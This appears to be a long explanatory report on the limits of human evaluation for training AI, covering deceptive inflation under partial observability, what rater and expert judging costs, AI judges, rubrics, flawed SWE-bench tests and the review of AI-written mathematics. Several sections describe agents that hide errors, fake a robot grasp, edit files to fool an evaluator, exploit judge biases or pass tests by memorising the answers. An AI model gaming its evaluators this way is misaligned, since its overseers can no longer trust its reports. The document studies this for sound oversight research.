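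A less suspicious rater wouldn't help, because below the 83% threshold the agent goes back to hiding errors. The agent doesn't learn to stop at any level of suspicion. A hidden attempt leaves the same log as stopping if it fails, and the rater sees the success if it works. Hiding errors therefore always looks better than stopping if the installation has any chance of working. This matters when that chance is below one in three, because stopping is then the right choice.

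In the paper's second example, an agent installs the programming language Python and can then try to install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can also choose a detailed log, which shows that the installation succeeded but lowers the reward by 1 point because the rater doesn't want to read it. A successful NumPy installation is worth 5 points, a failed one is worth −1, and the chance of success is 50%. The table leaves out the reward for installing Python, which is the same in every row.

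| What the agent does after installing Python | True return | To a rater 90% sure that silence means success | To a rater 10% sure that silence means success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries NumPy and logs only errors | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Tries NumPy with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the rater is more than 30% sure that silence means success, the agent learns to do nothing and still get credit, and below that level it learns to write long logs that nobody wants. Quiet installation is the best choice, but it never gets the highest rating at any level of trust. Its failures are visible and its successes look like inaction, so it always looks worse than doing nothing. The simulations mostly matched the predicted switching point, except in four cases where the agent wrote detailed logs when the theory predicted that it would do nothing.

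These examples suggest that developers can't fix the problem just by telling raters to be more careful or sceptical. In the NumPy example, it would be better to change what the rater sees, for instance by having the default log record a success in one line.

### Can a learner correct for what raters believe?

Standard RLHF treats each rating as a judgement of what the system actually did. If developers knew what the rater believed about each log, they could instead treat the rating of an incomplete log as a judgement of all the trajectories the rater thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. They could then try to estimate the value of each trajectory.

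This works for NumPy. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log means success. The learner can work out the value of Python alone from unambiguous logs, including those of failed installations. The rater values a silent log at 0.5 more than that. A 10% chance of a successful NumPy installation therefore adds 0.5, so the installation must be worth 5, which is correct.

In the CUDA example, a learner can't work out the value of each kind of success from the ratings, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had turned off error messages. Both kinds are worth 11, but the ratings reveal only the average of their values, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. If the rater considers them equally likely, the ratings fit values of 11 and 11, but also 1 for the ordinary installation and 21 for the one with error messages turned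 off. A learner that settled on the second pair would teach the agent to hide errors. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because the rater would give the same ratings in both cases.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Another return function fits the feedback if, apart from a constant, it differs from the true one by a function *D* with two properties:

1. Some assignment of rewards to individual states adds up to *D*.
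2. For every observation, *D* averages to zero under the rater's beliefs.

They call the set of all such functions the ambiguity. In the CUDA example, one such function is −10 for an ordinary success, +10 for a success with error messages turned off, and 0 for everything else. If the only function with both properties is zero everywhere, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant, and adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best.

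The researchers tested a learner that knew the simulated rater's exact beliefs, using the four cases discussed above.

| Case | Standard RLHF | Learner that knows the rater's beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Tries openly | Stops | Stop |
| NumPy, trusting rater | Stops | Installs quietly | Install quietly |
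| NumPy, suspicious rater | Writes a detailed log | Installs quietly | Install quietly |

Training with knowledge of the rater's beliefs produced the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard RLHF produced it in none. But the feedback is ambiguous in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second one to luck. The other two successes were the NumPy cases, where the theory guaranteed that the feedback contained enough information.

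In practice, developers would know a rater's beliefs only roughly. Small enough errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred return, provided there is no ambiguity. When there is ambiguity, correcting for beliefs can do harm. In one of the paper's examples, some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

### Beliefs about features

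Nobody who reads a log assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or a story is scary. They assume that the value of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features:

*V* = sum over features of (how strongly the feature is present) × (how much the rater values it)

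*H* = sum over features of (how strongly the rater believes it is present) × (how much the rater values it)

The values are the same in both lines, so a learner that knows what the rater believed can try to work them out from *H* and then calculate *V*.

Their example is the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. Suppose a grasp is the only feature that matters, and the rater gives a misleading clip 1 point. Standard RLHF assigns that point to the fake grasp. A learning method that accounts for the rater's mistaken belief assigns it to real grasping instead. The clip contains no real grasp, so it scores 0, and training gives the system an incentive to learn to grasp.

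This version also covers raters who see everything but misunderstand it. In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Because the evaluator never believes a flaw is present, the ratings don't show how bad flaws are and would even fit a return function that rewards flaws. Lang and Forré then add a fifth piece of code, with a flaw that the evaluator does notice. The ratings then determine the value of every feature, even though the evaluator still misses the first flaw.

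Suppose valid code gets 1 point when the rater sees no flaw in it and −4 when the rater sees one. A flaw must then lower the score by 5 points, so the learner can lower the score of code with a missed flaw from 1 to −4. Raters therefore don't have to notice every flaw, but they do have to notice each kind at least some of the time, and the learner has to know which flaw the rater missed.

Lang and Forré suggest getting this knowledge from large AI models. One model would process the full trajectory, and its internal representations would supply the features. A second model would process what the rater saw and stand in for the rater's beliefs. Developers would use the ratings and the second model's features to estimate how much the rater values each feature, then apply those values to the first model's features. They wouldn't need a list of the features people use, as long as a linear formula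 could translate the models' features into the human features and beliefs.

The hard part is making the second model miss what the rater misses. If the rater only lacks information, withholding the same information from the model may be enough. If the rater misunderstands something, Lang and Forré consider prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and don't test it. A prompt may change what the model writes without changing what it represents internally, and those representations would then still include the flaw the rater missed.

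### From toy examples to real raters

The installation examples each involve a few possible trajectories and a simulated rater, and Lang and Forré's examples are even smaller. Two results from more realistic settings support the prediction of deceptive inflation. One is a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, cited by Lang and Forré, in which a language model edited a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge, so the evaluator believed the model had completed a checklist. The other is the higher false positive rates that Wen and colleagues found among human raters. Neither result tests the part of the theory about beliefs.

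*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) later applies the same model to AI agents and concludes that an inferior policy can look optimal only if errors in its evaluation favour it enough to offset its lower true return.

The theory also leaves out what agents report about their own work, which is a common source of information about them. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, so an agent can suppress an error message but can't simply claim that the installation succeeded. They mention an AI that manages somebody's money and reports gains while the assets are losing value, but they don't analyze this case.

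Neither paper measures what real raters believe. For the CUDA example, developers could start by asking raters how likely a failure is when the log is silent. Real logs can run to thousands of lines and leave out many different things, so developers would first have to work out what to ask about.

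## What does human evaluation cost, and can cheaper judges stand in?

Reading a long log properly takes a rater time, and developers pay for that time. The bill for a set of human judgements is

cost = number of judgements × hours per judgement × hourly wage

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared the costs of human feedback and computing in their Atari experiments. Raters could give 5,000 answers in about 5 hours, or 3.6 seconds per answer, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. The computing for a training run took about a day on a rented machine and cost about $25. Because the two costs were already close, the researchers expected little further benefit from methods that needed fewer answers.

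Those answers were cheap because most people can see within a few seconds which of two clips of a simple game looks better. Professional work takes much longer to judge. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared finished pieces of work from their own occupations, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Writing answers takes even longer. The Information reported that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer PhD-level questions, which took about two hours each.

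Two hours per judgement therefore seems realistic for difficult work. The Swedish news article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (Dagens PS) gives an average wage of $111 an hour at Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI laboratories. The figure comes from Mercor's own website.

| | Atari clips, 2017 | Expert work, 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of judgements | 5,000 | 5,000 | none |
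| Time per judgement | 3.6 seconds | 2 hours | 2,000 times |
| Hourly wage | $7.25 | $111 | 15 times |
| Total | $36 | $1,110,000 | 31,000 times |

The cost grows mostly because each judgement takes longer. The experts would still cost $72,500 if they worked for the minimum wage, but only $555 if they charged $111 an hour and answered in 3.6 seconds.

The work also takes 10,000 hours, so 300 experts would each need most of a working week. Developers may have to pay more than once, because the reward model needs fresh labels as the policy changes. Four rounds of fresh labels would cost over $4 million.

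### What raters earn

Other figures for Mercor's average pay would change the total only a little. Mercor's home page gives an average of more than $95 an hour, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, has said it is around $125. At those rates, the 5,000 judgements would cost between $950,000 and $1.25 million.

Rates differ much more between professions. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* describes several of Mercor's offers from January 2026, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports the highest rate in the table.

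| Work | Hourly pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rating tasks | $12–25 | Dagens PS |
| Average for all AI trainers | $31 | Dagens PS |
| Captioning and rating videos | up to $45 | Mint |
| Law | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Finance | $60–180 | Dagens PS |
| Poetry | up to $150 | Mint |
| Medicine | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Civil rights law | $400 | PYMNTS |

Most of these are advertised rates, and raters may earn less. Dagens PS mentions a company that promised Swedish-speaking raters at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or a little over an hour's work at the average rate, so most must work short hours, earn well below that rate, or both.

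Laboratories may also be unable to find enough experts, even if they can pay for them. Foody says laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, though he has an interest in describing his product as scarce.

Time is the largest factor in the cost, so clients are tempted to limit it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a freelancer on a contract for a leading AI laboratory. Soon after she started, the client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task, and she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over. This is one person's account, but such rules give raters another reason to skim or use a chatbot. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software. A spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some of them using AI to critique the AI, which meant that clients had paid expert wages for chatbot feedback.

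### What the laboratories spend

Laboratories don't publish what they spend on human data, so the available totals are estimates. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays press reports about a financial document from Mercor, one supplier of human data. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, and about 91% of it, some $560 million, came from companies that develop AI models.

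Mercor pays its contractors about two thirds of its revenue. A laboratory that bought the 5,000 expert judgements at that markup would pay about $1.7 million, of which the experts would get $1.1 million.

Other suppliers are growing quickly too. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training rose from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. Inc. Russia cites a report that Micro1's rose from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, and that Mercor's reached $2 billion this summer. Together the three companies take in about $3.5 billion a year before paying their contractors. This total is projected from recent revenue, so it is higher than what they earned over the past year.

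Estimates for the whole industry are rougher. Perrigo (2025), in *How Meta's Scale Deal Upended the AI Data Industry*, describes how Meta's rivals moved their business to other suppliers after Meta invested $14 billion in Scale AI, another supplier. Lu (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, a recruiting company's blog post, credits Perrigo's article with the estimate that each major laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on human data. *Feeding the machine* says there are no good statistics, but cites investors and insiders who put the total at over $10 billion a year, nearly all of it from about five companies. That would be around $2 billion each, twice Lu's figure. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays an estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with American suppliers.

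None of these figures is for judging alone. Experts also write questions, model answers and tests, and the published totals don't separate these tasks.

### Asking fewer questions

The reward model saves more money than any other part of RLHF. Christiano and colleagues estimate that it cut human interaction by a factor of roughly 1,000. Without it, their $36 would have been about $36,000. By the same factor, the cost in the expert example would rise from $1.1 million to $1.1 billion, so this kind of training needs some substitute for the human rater.

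The researchers also asked for labels more often early in training, aiming to roughly halve the rate each time the number of training steps doubled. This gave the reward model a good start and still left some labels for later behaviour.

Developers can save more by asking raters only about cases that will improve the reward model. The 2017 method of asking where copies of the reward model make different predictions is a crude way to find these cases, because the predictions may differ most on strange clips that hardly matter for good play. The researchers would have preferred to choose each question by how much its answer was likely to improve the result, but they left that to later work.

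### Many cheap labels or a few good ones?

A developer with a fixed budget can also choose between raters. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice on multiple-choice tasks turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed ending fits a story. Good labels were always correct and cost 1 unit each, while cheap labels came from a small language model, were often wrong and cost 0.1 units each. They trained a larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, first on the cheap labels and then on the good ones.

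The table applies the paper's results to the earlier example. It prices a good label at $222, for two hours of an expert's time, and a cheap one at $22.20. The numbers of labels are approximate because the paper rounds the best proportions.

| Budget | Best purchase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $3,800 | Cheap labels only | 60% |
| $14,400 | Cheap labels only | 70% |
| $57,100 | About 1,220 cheap labels and 135 good ones | 77% |
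| $227,600 | About 420 cheap labels and 980 good ones | 82% |
| $909,500 | Good labels only | 87% |

Guessing would give 50%. With a small budget, the developer can't afford enough correct labels to teach the model much, but cheap labels still improve it. Once the model has learned nearly all it can from cheap labels, spending the next dollar on correct ones helps more. At $57,100, the developer spends about half the money on each kind. With a large budget, the developer can buy enough correct labels to train the model nearly as well as possible, and cheap ones no longer help.

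Mallen and Belrose also tried training on cheap labels first, then buying good ones only for the questions on which the model's answer was closest to 50–50. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at the $57,100 budget but made no difference at the others. The gain is small compared with the variation between runs, and training has to stop while the experts answer. Putting two examples with cheap labels into the prompt was simpler and worked better at the second-smallest budget, where it raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at almost no cost.

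The experiment's cheap labels came from a model, so the results may not hold for cheap human raters. If those raters all tend to favor confident answers, the larger model may learn the same bias, and a few expert labels may not be enough to correct it.

More capable models may also need fewer labels. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, about a thousand good labels didn't reliably bring out the knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but 256 brought out most of it in a 70-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 92% with only ten, although OpenAI's earlier training may have prepared it for such tests. Needing fewer labels could offset some of the rising cost of each judgement. But the labels in these tests only had to bring out knowledge the models already had, and it isn't clear that larger models also need fewer labels to learn what people want.

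### AI judges

An AI judge is a model that grades outputs in place of a human rater, unlike an AI assistant, which helps a person decide. Researchers usually validate a judge by having it grade outputs that people have also graded, then comparing how often it agrees with them to how often they agree with each other.

GDPval is an unusually demanding test of this kind, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task includes a request, often some reference files, and an expert's finished work, which takes about seven hours on average to produce. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared AI and human work without being told which was which, though they could sometimes guess from the style.

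Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts per task from each AI model and had three experts grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At over an hour per comparison and Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour, testing a single model would cost at least $220,000. Judging the work took much less time than doing it, which supports the assumption that evaluation is easier than generation. But three expert verdicts on one attempt would still cost at least $333 at Mercor's rate, while Patwardhan and colleagues value the average task itself at about $400, based on typical wages.

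To reduce this cost, the researchers trained an AI judge based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. They measured agreement with a simple score. A verdict counts as 1 if the AI's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and ½ for a tie, and

agreement = 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

averaged over all comparisons. The AI judge's agreement with experts was 65.7%, and the experts' agreement with each other was 70.8%.

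The five-point gap is larger than it looks. A judge that called every pair a tie would score at least 50%, because a tie is only half a point away from any other verdict. Counting only the points above 50%, the AI judge scores about three quarters as many as the experts.

Agreement isn't accuracy, either. Ignore ties for a moment, and suppose that each comparison has a right answer and that all mistakes are independent. Two experts who are each right with probability *p* agree when both are right or both are wrong:

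*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.708

This gives *p* = 0.82. A judge that is right with probability *q* agrees with such an expert with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Setting this probability to 0.657 gives *q* = 0.74. Under these assumptions, a five-point gap in agreement means an eight-point gap in accuracy.

The gap widens when several verdicts are combined. A majority of three such experts would be right 92% of the time, but asking the same AI judge three times would help much less because it would mostly repeat its mistakes. These figures are only illustrative, because in practice some of the experts' disagreement is a matter of taste and some of their mistakes are shared.

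Agreement also varied with the model being judged, and was highest for weaker models, whose work was easy to tell apart from an expert's. The AI judge agreed with experts less often about the work of OpenAI's own more capable models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. This is a problem for training, because a developer often wants to use its best model to judge a closely related one. Comparisons also become harder as the model being trained improves, so a judge that was accurate at the start may be less accurate by the end.

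The AI judge also couldn't go online or run any programming language except Python, and it had trouble with some fonts and sounds. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from its results because of limits like these. They still recommend human experts and don't consider the judge a full substitute.

#### What an AI judge inherits and adds

Comparing a judge with the raters it learned from won't reveal the mistakes they share, because each copied mistake counts as agreement. If crowdworkers accept most false answers that are stated confidently, a judge that also accepts them will look well calibrated.

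Automated judges have biases too, such as the bias towards length in OpenAI's reward model for summaries. The same judge scores every output, so a system in training can exploit such a bias thousands of times, whereas with a large pool of human raters it would have to find something that fools most of them.

Developers could have an AI judge grade every output and have experts check a random sample. If experts re-graded 250 of 5,000 outputs, at two hours each, their work would cost about $55,500, compared with $1.1 million for all 5,000. If the judge and the experts agreed about 66% of the time, a sample of this size would be enough to estimate that rate to within 6 points.

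A sample of 250 outputs checked by experts would be much worse at catching rare exploits. If a system fools the judge on 1% of outputs, the chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. If it does so on 0.1% of outputs, the chance is about 78%. Training makes successful exploits more common, so later samples are more likely to include them, but by then the system has already learned the behaviour. The experts would also have to recognise the exploits in the sample.

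### Written principles and rubrics

Developers can also put their judgement in writing and have a model apply it. With general principles, a model reads a pair of answers and picks the one that better fits, for example, a principle against helping people commit crimes. Its choices then train a reward model, just as a rater's would. Anthropic calls its version of this approach constitutional AI. A rubric is more specific. It lists what a good answer to a particular task should contain and gives points for each item:

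score = points for the criteria that the answer meets / total points

A rubric changes the first factor in the cost formula, because experts' time then depends on the number of tasks instead of the number of answers. If an expert takes two hours to write each rubric, 500 rubrics cost 500 × 2 × $111 = $111,000. Before computing costs, that is about $22 per verdict if each rubric is used to grade ten answers, and about 22 cents if it is used to grade a thousand. The rubrics also don't need rewriting every time the policy changes, unless the policy learns to exploit them.

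The drawback is that the expert has to decide what matters before seeing the answers. Suppose a rubric for contract summaries gives 2 points for the notice period, 2 for the cap on liability and 1 for the governing law. A summary that covers all three but includes an invented fourth clause gets 5 out of 5, while an accurate summary that leaves out the governing law gets 4. The expert can add a penalty for invented clauses, but only after thinking of them. A rater who read both summaries might have noticed the invented clause without being told to look for it. The hand-written backflip reward had the same problem, although a criterion in plain English can cover far more than a line of code.

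GDPval gives some idea of what a rubric could catch. When experts preferred the human's work to that of Claude, Gemini or Grok, the most common reason was that the model hadn't fully followed the instructions. Instructions are fairly easy to turn into rubric items, but the experts also considered style, structure, relevance and appearance, which are harder to specify.

In a related test, the researchers gave GPT-5 written instructions to check its work before handing it in, for instance by turning each page into an image and looking at the layout. The instructions eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, but the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%. The share of comparisons in which experts preferred its work rose by 5 percentage points. The results suggest that written criteria work best for faults that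 are easy to name and see, although the model was correcting its own work here, not grading answers for training.

To validate a rubric, researchers need to check whether the model and an expert agree on which criteria an answer meets, and whether the total scores rank answers in the order experts would choose without a rubric. A rubric can pass the first check and fail the second if it leaves out criteria that matter, even when the model applies the listed ones perfectly.

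### Automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can judge the output. A unit test runs code and checks that it gives the expected result. A proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. These checks cost almost nothing to run, and neither fatigue nor a confident tone affects their results. People still have to write them, and the companies that supply human raters have begun to sell such checks too. In July, Mercor bought a start-up that designs simulated software environments in which AI systems can learn tasks without a person grading each attempt, according to 茄子.

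An automatic check may accept bad work, as happened in the experiment where models learned to write wrong programs that passed two easy tests. It may also reject good work, and the benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how common that can be.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and has to repair it. It succeeds if the repaired code passes the project's own tests, which it isn't shown. Many of these tests turned out to be unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers for each, and selected 500 for SWE-bench Verified. Deciding which automatic tests to trust therefore took about 5,100 expert reviews, roughly the number in the cost example.

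The human screening of SWE-bench Verified still missed serious flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any fault they found. The audit found that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

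| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require a particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One narrow test tried to import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In a case with a wide test, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

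The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, not to the whole benchmark, and unfair tests are one reason a model would fail. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, which is 16% of the full 500 even if none of the others is flawed. If no correct solution could pass those 82, a model that hadn't seen the answers could score at most about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the gap between that and 100% may have been impossible to close.

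Some models passed nearly impossible tests, apparently because they had memorized the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 such problems. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce at least some of the original fixes or problem descriptions.

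Flawed tests like those in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark would do similar damage in training. A narrow test gives no reward to most correct solutions but rewards one that happens to use the expected name, which may teach a system to recall or guess what the programmer wrote.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too and found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. In its post about the SWE-bench Verified audit, OpenAI also pointed to GDPval, where trained reviewers judge each piece of work as a whole, and called that approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

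## What happens when there is too much for a person to check?

Larger pieces of work take longer to judge. In their 2017 experiments with clips of robots and games, Christiano and colleagues found that judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, except for the shortest clips.

Clips like these are about the easiest kind of long work to check, because a rater can watch them once from start to finish. In a contract or a computer program, something on page 3 may contradict something on page 90, so the rater has to compare parts as well as read them. Suppose a report has *n* sections, each section takes 5 minutes to read, and comparing any two for contradictions takes 1 minute. Checking everything then takes

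5*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 minutes

Checking then takes 95 minutes for 10 sections and 5,450 minutes, or about 91 hours, for 100. The longer report has ten times as many sections but takes about 57 times as long to check. Real documents usually need less checking than this because most sections have no bearing on most others, and good programmers divide their code so that each part depends on only a few others. For such work, checking time probably grows faster than the length but more slowly than the square of the length.

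A rater's attention doesn't grow to match. Information overload begins when the work would take longer to check than the time the rater has.

### Sampling, skimming and signs of quality

A rater with 95 minutes for the 100-section report could check 10 sections properly, including comparing them with each other. If the rater picks those sections at random, they have a 10% chance of catching a fault within a single section. They can catch a contradiction between two sections only if they pick both, which has a 0.9% chance (45 of the 4,950 possible pairs). Training on such ratings would penalise contradictions about a tenth as often as faults within one section.

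Academic reviewers also seem to check only part of a paper. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The criticisms of any two human reviewers overlapped by only 3.4%. Different tastes could explain part of this, but the human reviewers also missed valid criticisms, since 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct.

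A rater can also skim the whole work, as the raters with three minutes for a 5,000-token passage had to do, or judge it by signs that usually go with good work. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that academic reviewers have long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thought and a thorough description as a sign of a thorough method. That did little harm while good writing was hard to produce. Suppose half of all submissions are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones are polished. A polished paper then has an 82% chance of being sound. If AI makes 90% of the unsound papers polished too, that chance falls to 50%, the same as for any submission, so polish no longer helps the reviewer pick out sound work.

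Kostakos wants reviewers to mostly ignore the writing. His paper is an argument rather than a study, and its premise that reviewers must now assume the prose is always good seems too strong, since experts have found some recent AI-written research almost unreadable.

### Is checking easier than making?

The case for human evaluation relies on Leike's assumption that judging work is easier than producing it, but reviewers can be overloaded even if that is true. Suppose a piece of work takes a person seven hours to make and one hour to check, roughly the proportions in GDPval. One reviewer can keep up with seven workers. If AI lets each worker finish ten times as much, the same seven workers need ten reviewers, even though checking a piece still takes one-seventh as long as making it by hand.

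The assumption is safest for formal proofs. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results by an internal version of its model Astra. Finding the solutions used about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's prices for another model. People then used Astra to prepare the manuscripts, and Astra also formalised each argument in Lean.

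Formalising a proof takes extra work. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

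People still have to check what the computer has proved. If a theorem has assumptions that nothing can satisfy, Lean will accept a valid proof of any conclusion, because there is no case in which the conclusion could fail. A mathematician therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions, and decide whether they match the original problem and whether the result matters. This usually takes far less reading than checking the proof.

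An ordinary written proof offers no such shortcut. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on the ten research-level problems of the First Proof challenge. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". In May, another of its models solved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. According to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, OpenAI sent that proof privately to independent mathematicians, nine of whom signed a 19-page companion paper. That one proof took a lot of expert attention, and OpenAI released hundreds of proofs five months later.

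### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Experts typically need months or years to review a major result.

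About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If the same share applies to the manuscripts, about 420 have none. Reading those would take one expert eight years at a week each, which is probably optimistic for research mathematics. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a slightly different figure from a company representative, who said that OpenAI had published about 50% of the results without full verification.

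The first errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction in two others that relied on it. A reviewer who read only one of the dependent papers could have checked every step in it and still missed the error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. It says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

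There seems to be no count of the manuscripts that independent mathematicians have checked. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialty in number theory. He found only seven relevant and only one formally verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He warned that acceptance would take time. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of summaries overwhelming, at about 40 pages.

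Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The failures matter for judging the unchecked proofs because even a low false positive rate can produce many errors when the system makes thousands of attempts. To take invented numbers, suppose the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and OpenAI's screening let through 2% of its wrong attempts at the rest. OpenAI would then publish 374 results, and 74 of them, or about one in five, would be wrong.

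The writing made the checking harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. He said that as a journal editor he would have binned it. The proof may still be correct, so a reviewer who judges by the prose could reject good mathematics as well as accept bad.

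Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would at least have let mathematicians start with the results whose steps a computer had already checked.

### Research papers judged by people who know the answer

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents do such work when the judges are as well prepared as possible. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing for experiments to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

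The graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but they had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't support. One grader objected to concluding from a few failed attempts that no method of that kind could work. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same faults.

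The graders also complained about the writing. One called the paper he graded "dense and heavily hedged", and the other could not quickly tell what was important from what was noise. Some of the hedging came from the agents' response to AI reviewers. When the reviewers criticized a draft's soundness, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats without changing the underlying design. This gave the human graders more to read without improving the research.

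These were good conditions for human judgement, but they took a lot of the graders' time. The graders had spent months on the same questions before they saw the agents' papers, and the grading itself took days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. In this case, checking the work well depended on having already done similar work. A developer who wanted thousands of such judgements for training would soon run out of qualified people.

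The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the faults were serious enough that bias is unlikely to explain both rejections. The experiment is more limited as evidence about overload, because bad papers are easier to judge than nearly good ones, and it doesn't show whether the same experts would have found a single subtle error in an otherwise convincing paper.

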